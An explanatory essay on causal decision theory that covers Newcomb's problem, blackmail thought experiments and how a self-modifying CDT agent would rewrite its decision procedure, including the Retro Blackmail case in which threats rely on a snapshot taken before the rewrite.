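# Self-modifying causal decision theory agents and threats that predate the modification

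## Causal reasoning, threats and binding oneself in advance

Decision theory, a field between philosophy and economics, studies which option is best for an agent with given beliefs and preferences. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that the agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes CDT as the modern academic standard but argues against it.

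Causal and evidential reasoning lead to the same choice in most everyday decisions. They can differ when other people predict what an agent will do and act on their predictions, because the agent's act can then be strong evidence of what those people have already done without having any influence on it. Blackmail is often like this. A careful blackmailer picks victims who will pay, so a victim's readiness to pay is part of why the letter came. But once the letter has arrived, the victim's decision about paying cannot change whether it was sent.

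A CDT agent does badly in such cases and can foresee that it will. If it can also rewrite its own decision procedure, it has a reason to become an agent that does not give in to threats. This reason applies only to threateners whom the rewrite can causally affect, and some threateners may have already learned all they need from an earlier version of the agent. Much of the literature describes the agent as a computer program, since people can copy a program, read it and predict what it will do.

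### How a causal reasoner chooses

According to Arbital's online reference entry *Causal decision theories*, an agent evaluates an act by picturing the world at the moment of action, changing only the physical act, and running the laws of physics forward. Soares and Fallenstein make this precise with Judea Pearl's causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and each arrow runs from a cause to an effect. The agent finds the node for its own act, cuts every arrow leading into it, sets the node to the act under consideration, and recomputes everything downstream. All other variables keep their old values. The agent repeats this for each act and takes the one with the highest expected utility.

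The philosopher David Lewis had an earlier formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out and which gives the same advice in ordinary cases:

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Each K is a full hypothesis about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does now. Lewis deliberately uses the same probability P(K) for every act A, even though learning that one is the sort of agent who does A might be a good reason to revise it.

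Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the classic case where this matters. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box A with $1,000 in it and an opaque box B. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put $1,000,000 in B if she expected the agent to take only B, and nothing if she expected it to take both.

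| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let p be the agent's probability that B is full. Cutting the causal arrows into the act leaves p unchanged, so taking only B is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so a CDT agent takes both. If the prediction is instead allowed to vary with the choice, taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. These are also the average winnings of agents who make each choice.

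Causal decision theorists know these figures, and most still favour taking both boxes. They usually reply that the game rewards irrationality, since B is already full or empty and anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind gets nothing in exchange. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends taking both boxes in versions that people could actually stage, where the predictor examines the participant and fills the boxes before the participant starts to deliberate. The predictor in such a version need not be especially accurate, because with these prizes the two sums disagree once she is right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal treats near-perfect prediction separately, because he thinks only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could achieve it. If a simulated person would also be conscious, the participant cannot tell whether she is the simulation. The simulation's choice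 does cause B to be full or empty, so CDT then favours taking one box.

Both camps agree that a CDT agent would choose to become a one-boxer before the prediction is made, and this point matters more for threats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a causal theorist can consider it rational to cultivate the disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is not rational. A disposition acquired that early is one of the causes of the prediction, and on the figures above acquiring it is worth $979,000.

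### Commitments and threats

The idea that one can gain by giving up options predates Newcomb's problem. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960) describes commitment as a voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice. Its example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a $16,000 limit would not work, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would then cost him $22,000, more than it is worth to him, and the seller knows this.

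The trick fails if the seller cannot see the bet, in which case the buyer has given up flexibility and gained nothing. It also fails if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000, since then there is no sale. The seller may also offer the third party a modest sum to call off the bet.

A threat is a declaration that one will harm someone unless they comply. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups threats with promises as conditional strategic moves. The threatener's motive matters a good deal to the target. A *responsive threat* is one that the threatener makes only if he expects the target to give in. A kidnapper who finds out which families will pay makes responsive threats. A vandal who enjoys smashing windows and also asks for money does not, and a reputation for refusing will not deter him. An agent that makes itself refuse threats benefits by deterring such kidnappers,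 but it gains nothing against such vandals, who smash its windows when it refuses to pay.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised an example they call Counterfactual Blackmail. An artificial agent trades on the stock market and has grown rich. A researcher known for his honesty and his skill at predicting AI systems acquires its source code. For simplicity, they assume the code lets him predict the agent perfectly. He has developed a virus that will crash the market and cost him and the agent at least $150 million each. The virus lies dormant for a day after release, and only a $100 million payment from the agent will stop it. The researcher is very risk averse, so he will release the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay.

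| | Agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Virus released, agent pays | −$100 million | +$100 million |
| Virus released, agent refuses | −$150 million | −$150 million |
| No virus | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who cared only about his average return would need to put the chance of payment above 60% before making the threat. This researcher wants to be nearly certain of payment, so his threat is as responsive as possible.

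When the demand arrives, the virus has already been released. The release is upstream of the choice to pay or refuse in the agent's causal graph, so the agent treats it as fixed whichever option it considers. Paying would lose $100 million and refusing would lose $150 million, so the agent pays. The researcher had read the agent's code, predicted that it would pay, and released the virus for that reason. The researcher would not have released the virus against an agent that would refuse, so such an agent would have lost nothing.

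Suppose that, before the researcher has the code, the agent can take a step that will make it refuse any such demand. The step changes the code he will read, which causally affects his prediction and therefore his decision whether to release the virus. The agent expects to lose $100 million without the step and nothing with it. A CDT agent therefore binds itself, and would pay up to $100 million for the means to do so. Its preferences and decision theory are the same at both moments, but the researcher decides before the later choice, so only the earlier one can affect his decision.

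The example does not depend on perfect prediction. Suppose that the researcher sometimes misjudges an agent that has bound itself, and releases the virus anyway with probability e. The bound agent then expects to lose e × $150 million, while an agent that pays loses $100 million for certain, so binding is worthwhile as long as e is below two-thirds. This threshold is the demand divided by the damage, so small demands backed by enormous damage are the hardest to refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, a program will publish a secret, costing each party $1,000,000, unless the target wires $1,000. If the blackmailer wrongly targets refusers more than 0.1% of the time, paying is the cheaper policy.

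Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent's change of mind counts against CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares think it does because, in their view, a correct theory of rational choice would not give its followers a reason to drop it. They also report that some causal theorists, including James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as rational. Both sides nonetheless expect a CDT agent to pay if it is unbound when the demand comes, and to bind itself if it gets the chance early enough.

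### Rewriting as a way of binding oneself

Commitments that depend on outsiders can fail, as Schelling's seller shows when he tries to buy off the third party. Worse, the agent itself will want to escape the commitment. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes a CDT agent that expects to face Newcomb's problem and might pay $100,000 for an assistant to stand nearby and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves box A behind. Once the prediction has been made, the same agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away, because its decision procedure has not changed.

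A *rewrite* is an event in which an agent changes its own decision procedure or hands control to a successor with a different one. It removes that pressure because afterwards no part of the agent does the calculation that favours paying, so no part wants to escape the commitment. A rewrite can also apply to far more cases than a bet on one house, since it covers every case that fits the new rule, even if the agent doesn't know in advance which cases those will be.

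Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the point with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A CDT agent that faces an exact copy of itself defects, because its choice does not cause the copy's choice. The copy defects too, and each gets 1. If the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied, it makes itself a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2. More generally, whenever a CDT agent foresees a problem in which CDT will score badly, it has a causal reason to stop using CDT for that problem. The procedure it would choose for itself instead is called Son-of-CDT.

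Schelling's requirement of visibility still holds, since a rewrite can deter only those who can observe or infer it. In Counterfactual Blackmail the researcher reads the source code, so the agent doesn't have to do anything else to make its rewrite visible.

Some theorists prefer an agent that doesn't need to modify itself. Logical decision theory (LDT) is a family of theories, the best known of which are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory. They treat a choice as fixing the output of every instance of the same decision procedure, including any model of it that a predictor consults. Functional decision theory, the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, keeps the graph surgery of CDT but performs it on a node for the output of the decision function, so that a prediction of the choice changes along with the choice. In the case of the researcher's virus, an LDT agent compares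 two policies. If its policy is to pay, the virus comes and it loses $100 million; if its policy is to refuse, no virus comes. It therefore refuses, and needs neither a bond nor advance notice to do so. However, while Pearl gave an account of how to learn causal structure from observation and experiment, nobody has a comparable account of what else would be different if a given procedure had a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for functional decision theory.

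### Four events in order

In the happy version of Counterfactual Blackmail the agent binds itself before the researcher gets the code. Suppose that he gets it earlier. Call a copy of the agent, or detailed knowledge of it, as it was before the rewrite a *snapshot*. The events then fall in this order:

| 1. Creation | 2. Snapshot | 3. Rewrite | 4. Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts to run, with CDT as its decision procedure | Someone copies the agent or learns in detail how it works | The agent replaces its decision procedure | The holder of the snapshot predicts the agent's response, and a threat arrives if he expects payment |

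Nothing the agent does at the third event can alter the copy on the researcher's disk. But if he is good enough at his work, he can tell from the old code that the agent will rewrite itself, what it will become, and how the new version will answer a demand for $100 million. His decision is therefore correlated with the rewrite, even though the rewrite has no causal influence on anything he consults. Soares and Fallenstein call this case Retro Blackmail. If a CDT agent knows that someone else already has a copy of its old code when it chooses its new decision procedure, does it have any reason to make itself refuse that person?

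## What a causal reasoner would rewrite itself into

A CDT agent decides what to rewrite itself into the same way it decides anything else. It works out the causal consequences of installing each program it could become, then installs the best one. Soares and Fallenstein care about the result because it bears on an objection to their field. If choosing a decision procedure is itself a decision problem, a clever enough agent could presumably solve it, and its designers would not have to. They answer that a self-modifying CDT agent would fix many of its faults but not a whole class of them. To identify that class, they return to the agent that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy and give it a second chance to rewrite itself.

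### The copied agent

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| t=1 | The agent may rewrite itself |
| t=2 | Someone copies the agent |
| t=3 | The agent and the copy may each rewrite themselves |
| t=4 | The two play the Prisoner's Dilemma once |

As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

At t=1 there is no copy yet, and whatever program the agent installs will end up in both players. As in the simpler version, becoming a cooperator earns it 2 instead of 1, so the agent rewrites itself to cooperate. Randomising doesn't help, since a program that cooperates with probability q, independently in each player, earns 1 + q on average, which is highest when q is 1. All this assumes that neither player can tell which is the original. Otherwise, a selfish agent would write a program that defects in the original and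 cooperates in the copy.

Now suppose the agent did not take that chance. At t=3 the copy is a separate machine, so changes the agent makes to its own code do not affect it. Let p be the probability that the copy cooperates at t=4, for any reason. Becoming a cooperator is then worth 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and staying a defector is worth 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. The agent therefore rejects the rewrite whatever p is. The copy rejects it by the same calculation, so both defect and each gets 1.

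The agent would have paid up to 1 at t=1 for a rewrite that it refuses even for free at t=3, because by then it can no longer causally affect the copy.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that a programmer who can alter one of the two players after the copying, but before the game, should make that player defect, because the alteration doesn't change the other player. The CDT agent refuses at t=3 because it reasons as if it were this programmer, even though its copy faces the same decision and will make the same choice. Many causal theorists accept that the choices will match and still think it rational to defect against a perfect copy.

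### A counterfactual fixed at the time of the rewrite

To maximise expected utility, an agent needs a rule for imagining what would happen if it acted otherwise. Soares and Fallenstein call the combination of preferences and such a rule an *optimization target*. An agent that runs CDT afresh at every moment has constant preferences but a changing target, because each time it rebuilds its causal counterfactuals, more of the world has become unalterable. At t=1, its counterfactuals let the copy's move vary with its own choice, but by t=3 they hold that move constant.

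The agent at t=3 will make a mistake as judged by the target at t=1, so the earlier agent has reason to stop the drift. The general result is that a CDT agent that rewrites itself at time t will install a procedure that, from then on, takes whatever act would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t. The new procedure does well in every Newcomb-like problem that begins after t, but still does badly in those that began before.

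In a causal graph, ordinary CDT cuts the arrows into the agent's present act, while son-of-CDT permanently cuts the arrows into the rewrite. To make a later decision, son-of-CDT compares policies, which map each possible observation to an action. It finds the policy that would have had the best consequences if installed at t, then takes the action that policy assigns to its actual observation. Other people's later readings of the code vary with the policy because they are effects of the rewrite, while anything upstream of the rewrite keeps its old probability.

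So the new procedure doesn't act on every correlation between its acts and the world. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. They imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take only one box, made before the predictor makes her prediction, and one to give up smoking before the cancer spreads. The agent accepts the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box, but rejects the second because becoming a non-smoker does nothing to the lesion. Yudkowsky (2010) had already made the argument in *Timeless Decision Theory*, with chewing gum in place of cigarettes. He claims there that a causal agent able to modify itself would imitate a timeless one, a member of the LDT family, "on a large class of problems", which leaves room for exceptions.

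### The 7am agent

Arbital illustrates the exceptions with a CDT agent that gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. The agent expects to play Newcomb's problem with predictors who all make their predictions at 9am. Some use a scan of the agent taken at 8am, and others use a scan taken at 6am.

| | Scan at 8am | Scan at 6am |
|---|---|---|
| Does the rewrite causally affect the prediction? | Yes | No |
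| What Son-of-CDT takes | Only box B | Both boxes |
| What it receives if the predictor never errs | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

A good predictor who scans the agent at 6am foresees the 7am rewrite, so it expects the same program to be running at 9am as a predictor who scans after 7am. The agent knows this and still treats the two predictors differently. It would also cooperate with a clone made after 7am but defect against one made at 6am, even though the earlier clone can rewrite itself at 7am too and becomes exactly the same program. Logical decision theorists generally describe Son-of-CDT as using LDT for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed earlier.

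The agent includes the second half of that rule, the exception for scans made before the rewrite, because it counts the exception as worth $1,000. Let q be the probability, as the agent sees it at 7am, that a predictor with a 6am scan will fill box B. The agent expects the new program to collect q × $1,000,000 from this predictor without the exception, and q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 with it. It uses the same q in both sums because its rewrite has no effect on the scan. If it let q vary with the program it was about to install, it would drop the exception, but an agent that reasoned like that would have been taking one box all along. A program that always takes one box would be simpler, and against an accurate predictor it would find box B full no matter when the scan took place. If the predictor with the 6am scan is right 99% of the time, the exception costs the agent $979,000 on average.

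The same calculation applies if the agent builds a separate successor instead of editing itself. A CDT agent that wants, say, as many factories as possible will choose the successor with the exception, even though full LDT successors end up richer and can build more. The agent reasons causally, so it concludes that its choice of successor won't affect what someone with a 6am scan will do, and that the successor with the exception will get an extra $1,000.

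### Why later descendants keep the cutoff

A second rewrite would not help either. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, every descendant of the original CDT agent keeps the same "magic moment", the time when the original agent first wrote new code. If the program installed at 7am builds a successor at noon, the successor's magic moment is still 7am.

The 7am program could give its successor a cutoff of noon. The successor would then take both boxes from a predictor that had scanned this family of programs at 8am, and would find box B empty. This is a bad policy by a counterfactual fixed at 7am, because the 8am scan was an effect of the 7am program and a different policy would have filled the box. The program could instead move the cutoff back to 6am. The successor would then give up $1,000 when it met a predictor with a 6am scan, and the program sees no gain in return because it holds that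 prediction constant. Only a cutoff of 7am avoids both losses, so the program gives its successor the same cutoff it has. The successor will reason the same way when it chooses a cutoff for its own successor.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski says a property "tiles" if, roughly, it survives as an agent changes itself or builds other agents, and he looks for safety properties that tile. The 7am cutoff tiles too, so the agent's descendants will keep what it gained at 7am but will never win back anything from before then. If a CDT agent puts off its first rewrite until noon, all its descendants will have a noon cutoff and will lose to anybody who scanned the original agent that morning.

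### Should a decision theory recommend itself?

Well before anyone applied the point to AI, philosophers had noticed that an agent using CDT can conclude that it should use a different decision method. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, traces the discussion to Brian Skyrms, who observed in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a sequence of problems is itself a decision problem. A method is *self-recommending* if an agent using it to make that choice would choose the same method.

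A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that an agent could face. Meacham calls a decision rule self-recommending, relative to given beliefs and preferences, when the comprehensive strategies its followers would actually carry out are among those the rule itself ranks best. He sets aside agents who expect to forget what they know, change their values or stop following the rule, since anyone might want a different rule for a future self like that.

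CDT still fails, and Meacham's example doesn't even need a predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another, faster and faster. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses 10 for being thrown out of Eden. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so a causal reasoner takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. By CDT's own reckoning, a rule that had her stop after 100 pieces would be far better. (Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them, fails on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent.)

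The failure goes away if Eve can bind herself in advance, and Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded in 2004 that such cases only show how useful binding is. Meacham rejects that defence, comparing it to an older attempt to rescue CDT by letting agents randomise. He objects that people mostly lack the means and that adding options makes it a different problem. This objection has less force against a program that can rewrite itself. But Meacham also describes a Newcomb predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Binding cannot affect the prediction in that case, so the causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

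That last case shows that a decision theory can pass the test and still leave its agent poor. When the prediction predates the agent, no strategy does better causally than taking both boxes, so CDT gives the agent no reason to modify itself. Son-of-CDT is in the same position with its 6am predictors. The test is also easy to pass. Arbital notes that a theory that always takes the alphabetically first option passes, because "Alphabetical" comes before both "Causal" and "Logical".

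Whether failing the test refutes a theory is more contentious. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no self-undermining theory can be correct, because it could never be irrational for an ideal agent to use the true account of rationality. But his formal results concern problems in which the options are independent of the state of the world, and he scores a theory only by the options it selects. When a predictor reads the agent's code, using a theory has effects apart from the acts it leads to. A correct theory could then leave its users worse off if somebody punished them for using it. So I doubt that a causal theorist has to accept Pettigrew's conclusion for Newcomb's problem.

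Soares and Fallenstein credit Burgess's *The Newcomb Problem* (2004) with explaining why a CDT agent would pay to commit itself early. Causal theorists can accept this and still defend taking both boxes. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it, committing turns the later self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. CDT can then recommend becoming the automaton while still advising anyone who has a decision to make to take both boxes.

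Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, even counts a kind of consistency over time in CDT's favour. He proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and argues that standard evidential theory violates this while standard causal theory does not. Suppose the boxes are already filled and the player will see inside them before her choice takes effect. An evidential reasoner wants one box now but knows she will want both after looking, whereas a causal reasoner wants both throughout. This is compatible with the case of the copied agent, which changes its mind between t=1 and t=3 because it loses causal influence, not because it learns anything.

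### Could Son-of-CDT be almost anything?

Critics object that Son-of-CDT is not a definite theory, because a CDT agent will install whatever decision procedure it expects to do best, and which one that is depends on the world it expects to live in. Arbital describes two such worlds. In one, a predictor called Upsilon fills box B only for agents who choose by alphabetical order. In the other, a predictor called Omicron hits CDT agents with a sledgehammer whatever they do. Arbital considers these tests unfair because they reward or punish agents for how they decide rather than what they decide. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss a similar alphabet dilemma for the same reason.

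But a CDT agent choosing its next program doesn't care whether a test is fair. If it expects Upsilon to inspect it at 8am, it should install alphabetical choice, at least for dealings with Upsilon. If it expects Omicron, it can install almost anything other than CDT. The slogan about LDT after 7am therefore holds only where other parties respond to the agent's behaviour, not the reasoning behind it.

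Even among fair problems, the best rewrite depends on whom the agent expects to face. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split of $10, and both get nothing if the other rejects it. An ordinary CDT responder accepts $1. Arbital remarks that a responder might prefer to be a rock with "Reject all under $9" written on it. Suppose that a fraction r of proposers will read the responder's code and offer the least it will accept, while the rest have committed to offering $1 regardless. If the responder can't tell them apart, the rock earns $9 × r on average and a responder that accepts everything earns $1, so the rock does better only if r is above one-ninth. Two CDT agents with identical preferences, rewriting at the same moment, would install opposite rules if one thought r was above one-ninth and the other thought it was below. Similarly, an agent might sensibly install a rule to pay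 if it expected most demands to come from people who would threaten it whatever its policy was and strike if it refused.

Soares and Fallenstein concede that CDT includes no method for constructing the causal graph, which is harder to do when an agent runs on several machines and the boundary between it and its environment is unclear. If new code reaches those machines one at a time, it is unclear which event counts as the rewrite. Any program that differs from a best program only in situations the agent considers impossible is equally good by the agent's standards, so "Son-of-CDT" refers to a set of programs rather than a single program.

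In one respect, though, Son-of-CDT is better founded than the LDT it resembles. LDT still lacks an account of what else would change if an algorithm's output were different. A CDT agent choosing a program at 7am can often do without that account, because a prediction someone makes by reading the new code is an ordinary effect of that code.

The objection leaves the cutoff standing. Apply Lewis's formula to the choice of a program X:

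EU(X) = Σ P(K) × U(K and X)

Each hypothesis K now includes everything that the rewrite cannot influence, such as what an early scan contains and what its holder will predict from it. The agent gives K the same probability whichever program it is considering, so it never treats a program as making a favourable early prediction more likely, whatever the environment rewards. If Upsilon inspected the agent at 6am, the agent has no more reason to install alphabetical choice for him than to install one-boxing for an early Newcomb predictor, or refusal for a blackmailer who already has its old code.

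The formula limits the agent's reasons, but the agent may still either refuse or give in. A CDT agent might install a refusal that covers holders of early scans because others will later see how it treats them, or because a rule without exceptions takes less computation to run and is easier for others to verify. Each of these benefits comes through people or machines that the rewrite can still affect. If the blackmailer acts in secret and the exception takes no effort to write, none of these benefits applies.

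## Threats based on what the agent was before the rewrite

Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail uses the same virus and sums of money as Counterfactual Blackmail, but the agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has its original code and before he decides whether to release the virus. The agent and the researcher both know this, so he has to allow for the rewrite when he predicts whether the agent will pay.

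The *patch* is the rewrite on offer, which makes the agent refuse every demand of this kind. When the researcher works through the old code, on paper or by running it, the agent he is following faces the same choice about the patch. This agent is the *predicted instance*.

An agent whose old code led predictably to the patch would be safe, since the researcher would foresee a refusal and not release the virus. But a CDT agent rejects the patch. Soares and Fallenstein present its reasoning as a monologue, roughly as follows. The researcher acts on what the predicted instance does, which the agent's choice doesn't control. If the instance patches itself, the virus never comes, whatever the agent does. If the instance doesn't, the virus comes anyway, and then it is better to be able to pay, so the patch can only do harm.

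They contrast this with a monologue that they would like a decision theory to endorse, which agrees with the first on every physical fact in the story. In it, the agent reasons that the instance is considering the same question in the same way, so it will reach the same conclusion. If the agent patches itself, so does the instance, and no virus comes. If the agent doesn't, neither does the instance, and the virus comes, so the agent patches itself.

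The CDT agent would decline the patch even if offered it before the researcher stole the code, as long as he was going to steal the original version.

### The argument step by step

1. The researcher releases the virus only if he expects the agent to pay.
2. His expectation comes from the original code, from which he works out whether the agent will patch itself and how it will then answer him.
3. Nothing the agent does now can causally influence the original code or the choice of the predicted instance.
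4. A CDT agent gives the same probability, under each of its options, to anything those options can't causally influence.
5. If the virus comes, an agent with the patch loses $150 million and an agent without it loses $100 million.
6. By the agent's reckoning, then, the patch leaves the chance of the virus where it was and makes the virus more expensive. The agent declines it.

The researcher can follow this argument as well as the agent can. He concludes that the agent will pay, and releases the virus.

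The agent does not use the threat's responsiveness in its deliberation, and would decline the patch for the same reasons if the researcher released viruses at random. Responsiveness matters to the complaint against the agent because it is why a predictable refuser would have lost nothing. A *snapshot-based threat* is a responsive threat whose maker predicts the target's behavior from a snapshot, taking into account any rewrite the target will later make.

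### What the patch costs

Soares and Fallenstein don't write out the agent's sum, but their figures are enough to do it. Let r be the agent's probability that the predicted instance patches itself. The virus then comes with probability 1 − r, and the agent uses the same r for both options:

EU(patch) = −$150 million × (1 − r)

EU(no patch) = −$100 million × (1 − r)

The patch therefore costs $50 million × (1 − r), which is never less than zero.

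| r | With the patch | Without it | Cost of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$150 million | −$100 million | $50 million |
| 0.5 | −$75 million | −$50 million | $25 million |
| 0.9 | −$15 million | −$10 million | $5 million |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent is unlikely to stay in the middle rows for long, because r is a belief about a program just like itself. If the agent is inclined to reject the patch, it has strong evidence that the instance is too. So r falls, which makes the patch look more expensive and the agent more inclined to reject it. The agent ends up near r = 0, where the patch costs the full $50 million.

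This explains the paper's odd footnote that a CDT agent expecting retro-blackmail might pay $49 million to *avoid* the patch. The amount depends on how sure the agent is that the instance will avoid it too, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent could consistently be certain of this under some ways of drawing the causal graph. An agent that is certain pays the $49 million, then pays the researcher $100 million, and considers itself $1 million better off than if it had accepted the patch. An agent that predictably patched itself would have kept all $149 million.

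At r = 1 the two options tie. An agent that is certain the instance will patch itself loses nothing by patching itself too, and if it does, its belief turns out to be true. A CDT agent could therefore escape Retro Blackmail without inconsistency, but it would need a good deal of luck. CDT doesn't require the agent to be certain, and if r is even slightly lower, at 0.999, the agent expects to do $50,000 better by declining to patch itself.

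The source of the patch also matters. Suppose the agent's programmers install it on a whim that could not be predicted from the old code. The researcher still expects payment, so he releases the virus and the patched agent loses $150 million. By anybody's standards, the agent would be right to pay to prevent that loss. Soares and Fallenstein's example of a programmer who alters one of two copied players is similar, since the other player doesn't change. The dispute concerns only patches that the researcher could have foreseen.

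### How good the prediction must be

Soares and Fallenstein call it a common misconception that such problems need a perfect predictor. They suggest that an agent's own programmers, who know in detail how it works, might predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

Errors in fact make the CDT agent more determined to decline. Suppose that the researcher mistakes an instance that patches itself for one that will pay with probability e, and overlooks one that would pay with probability m. The agent's probability of meeting the virus is then

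v = r × e + (1 − r) × (1 − m)

and the patch costs $50 million × v. If e is 2%, the patch costs $1 million even at r = 1, so the tie has gone and the lucky escape with it.

Errors do much less to weaken the case for being an agent that predictably patches itself. If both error rates are 10%, such an agent loses $15 million on average, while one that predictably doesn't patch itself loses $90 million. With m still at 10%, patching would become the worse policy only if e exceeded 60%, and a researcher who wants to be quite sure of getting his money wouldn't act on predictions that bad.

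Against a CDT agent, the researcher hardly needs a simulation anyway. Once he recognises that the code runs CDT, the six steps tell him what it will do about the patch. He could still go wrong by forgetting that the agent can rewrite itself, and this changes what the agent ought to do:

| What the researcher goes by | Best choice by CDT | Best choice by LDT |
|---|---|---|
| The old code, as if it could never change | Decline the patch | Decline the patch |
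| The old code and the rewrite it will lead to | Decline the patch | Accept the patch |
| The new code | Accept the patch | Accept the patch |

A researcher who forgets about the rewrite will send the virus to patched and unpatched agents alike, so refusing only adds to the damage. The theories differ on how to treat a researcher who is clever enough to predict the rewrite, and a CDT agent treats him exactly like the one who forgot.

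### Whether to hold the prediction fixed

Everyone accepts that the patch has no causal influence on the old code. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their functional decision theorist doesn't believe in signals that travel back in time. The disagreement over step 4 is about whether an agent should hold a prediction fixed merely because it can't cause the prediction to change.

They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. They argue that imagining the agent choosing differently while the prediction stays the same is like imagining one calculator showing 3,159 while the sum is still 7,336. By contrast, if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the match is a coincidence, and the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if somebody had bought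 a green one in Paris.

On this view, the researcher's prediction is a second calculator. The comparison is most damaging to CDT when the researcher never errs. The agent can lose $150 million only if it patches itself and the researcher expected it not to. Its entire case against the patch rests on this outcome, which it believes is impossible.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper that he later posted on his blog, Schwarz denies that causal theorists have to imagine anything impossible. When they ask what would happen if you took one box, they imagine that your decision procedure chooses one box and that the predictor has got you wrong, as she has got others wrong before. He thinks functional decision theory does need impossible suppositions, since it asks what would be true if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have. If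 such suppositions work as they do in a proof by contradiction, anything follows from them, including that a box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that both sides' hypotheticals contain impossibilities and defend theirs by the results. The charge of impossibility therefore seriously weakens CDT only in the idealised case of an infallible predictor. If a researcher errs one time in a hundred, everything the CDT agent imagines is possible.

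CDT's way of holding things fixed can look bad even when nobody is making threats. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a story in which Death will come for a traveller tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has perfectly predicted which city she will be in from a detailed past observation of the world, which is effectively a snapshot. Somebody offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that would give her an even chance of avoiding Death. She values survival at $1,000,000. If she follows CDT, she treats Death's location as independent of her own, so one city or the other always seems to offer at least an even chance of survival, and the coin looks worthless. She won't pay the dollar, even though she knows she will die without the coin. Schwarz says most causal theorists wouldn't agree that CDT errs in Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death*, a close relative of this case, but CDT's verdict is still hard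 to accept.

Holding things fixed also protects the agent in Evidential Blackmail, another case from Soares and Fallenstein. The trading agent sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a letter asking for $100 million if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. The letter explains all this. An agent that follows evidential decision theory pays, because recipients who pay turn out to have no scandal. A CDT agent keeps its money, because paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. An agent that stopped holding anything fixed would avoid the virus but pay when it got the letter. LDT is supposed to hold the scandal fixed and let the prediction vary, so an LDT agent has to be able to tell the two kinds of fact apart.

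Soares and Fallenstein consider a variant of CDT that, instead of reacting to a demand once it has arrived, picks the best policy before taking account of what it has observed, then follows it. This variant refuses in Counterfactual Blackmail but still pays in Retro Blackmail, so reacting to demands is not the underlying problem. The variant ranks policies by their causal consequences, which don't include what the old code leads the researcher to expect.

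Soares suggests a different reason for giving up independence. In *Notes on Can You Control the Past*, he distinguishes a whole person, including everything she has seen and learned, from her decision algorithm, which is a much smaller part of her. The algorithm exists in many more places than the whole person does, so it can affect times before she existed. The trading agent, with its memories and its accounts, can't affect the old code. But its algorithm for deciding about the patch also runs whenever somebody reasons accurately through that code. The choice and the prediction are independent if the choice belongs to this one machine but not if it belongs to the algorithm, and no physical measurement will settle which description is right.

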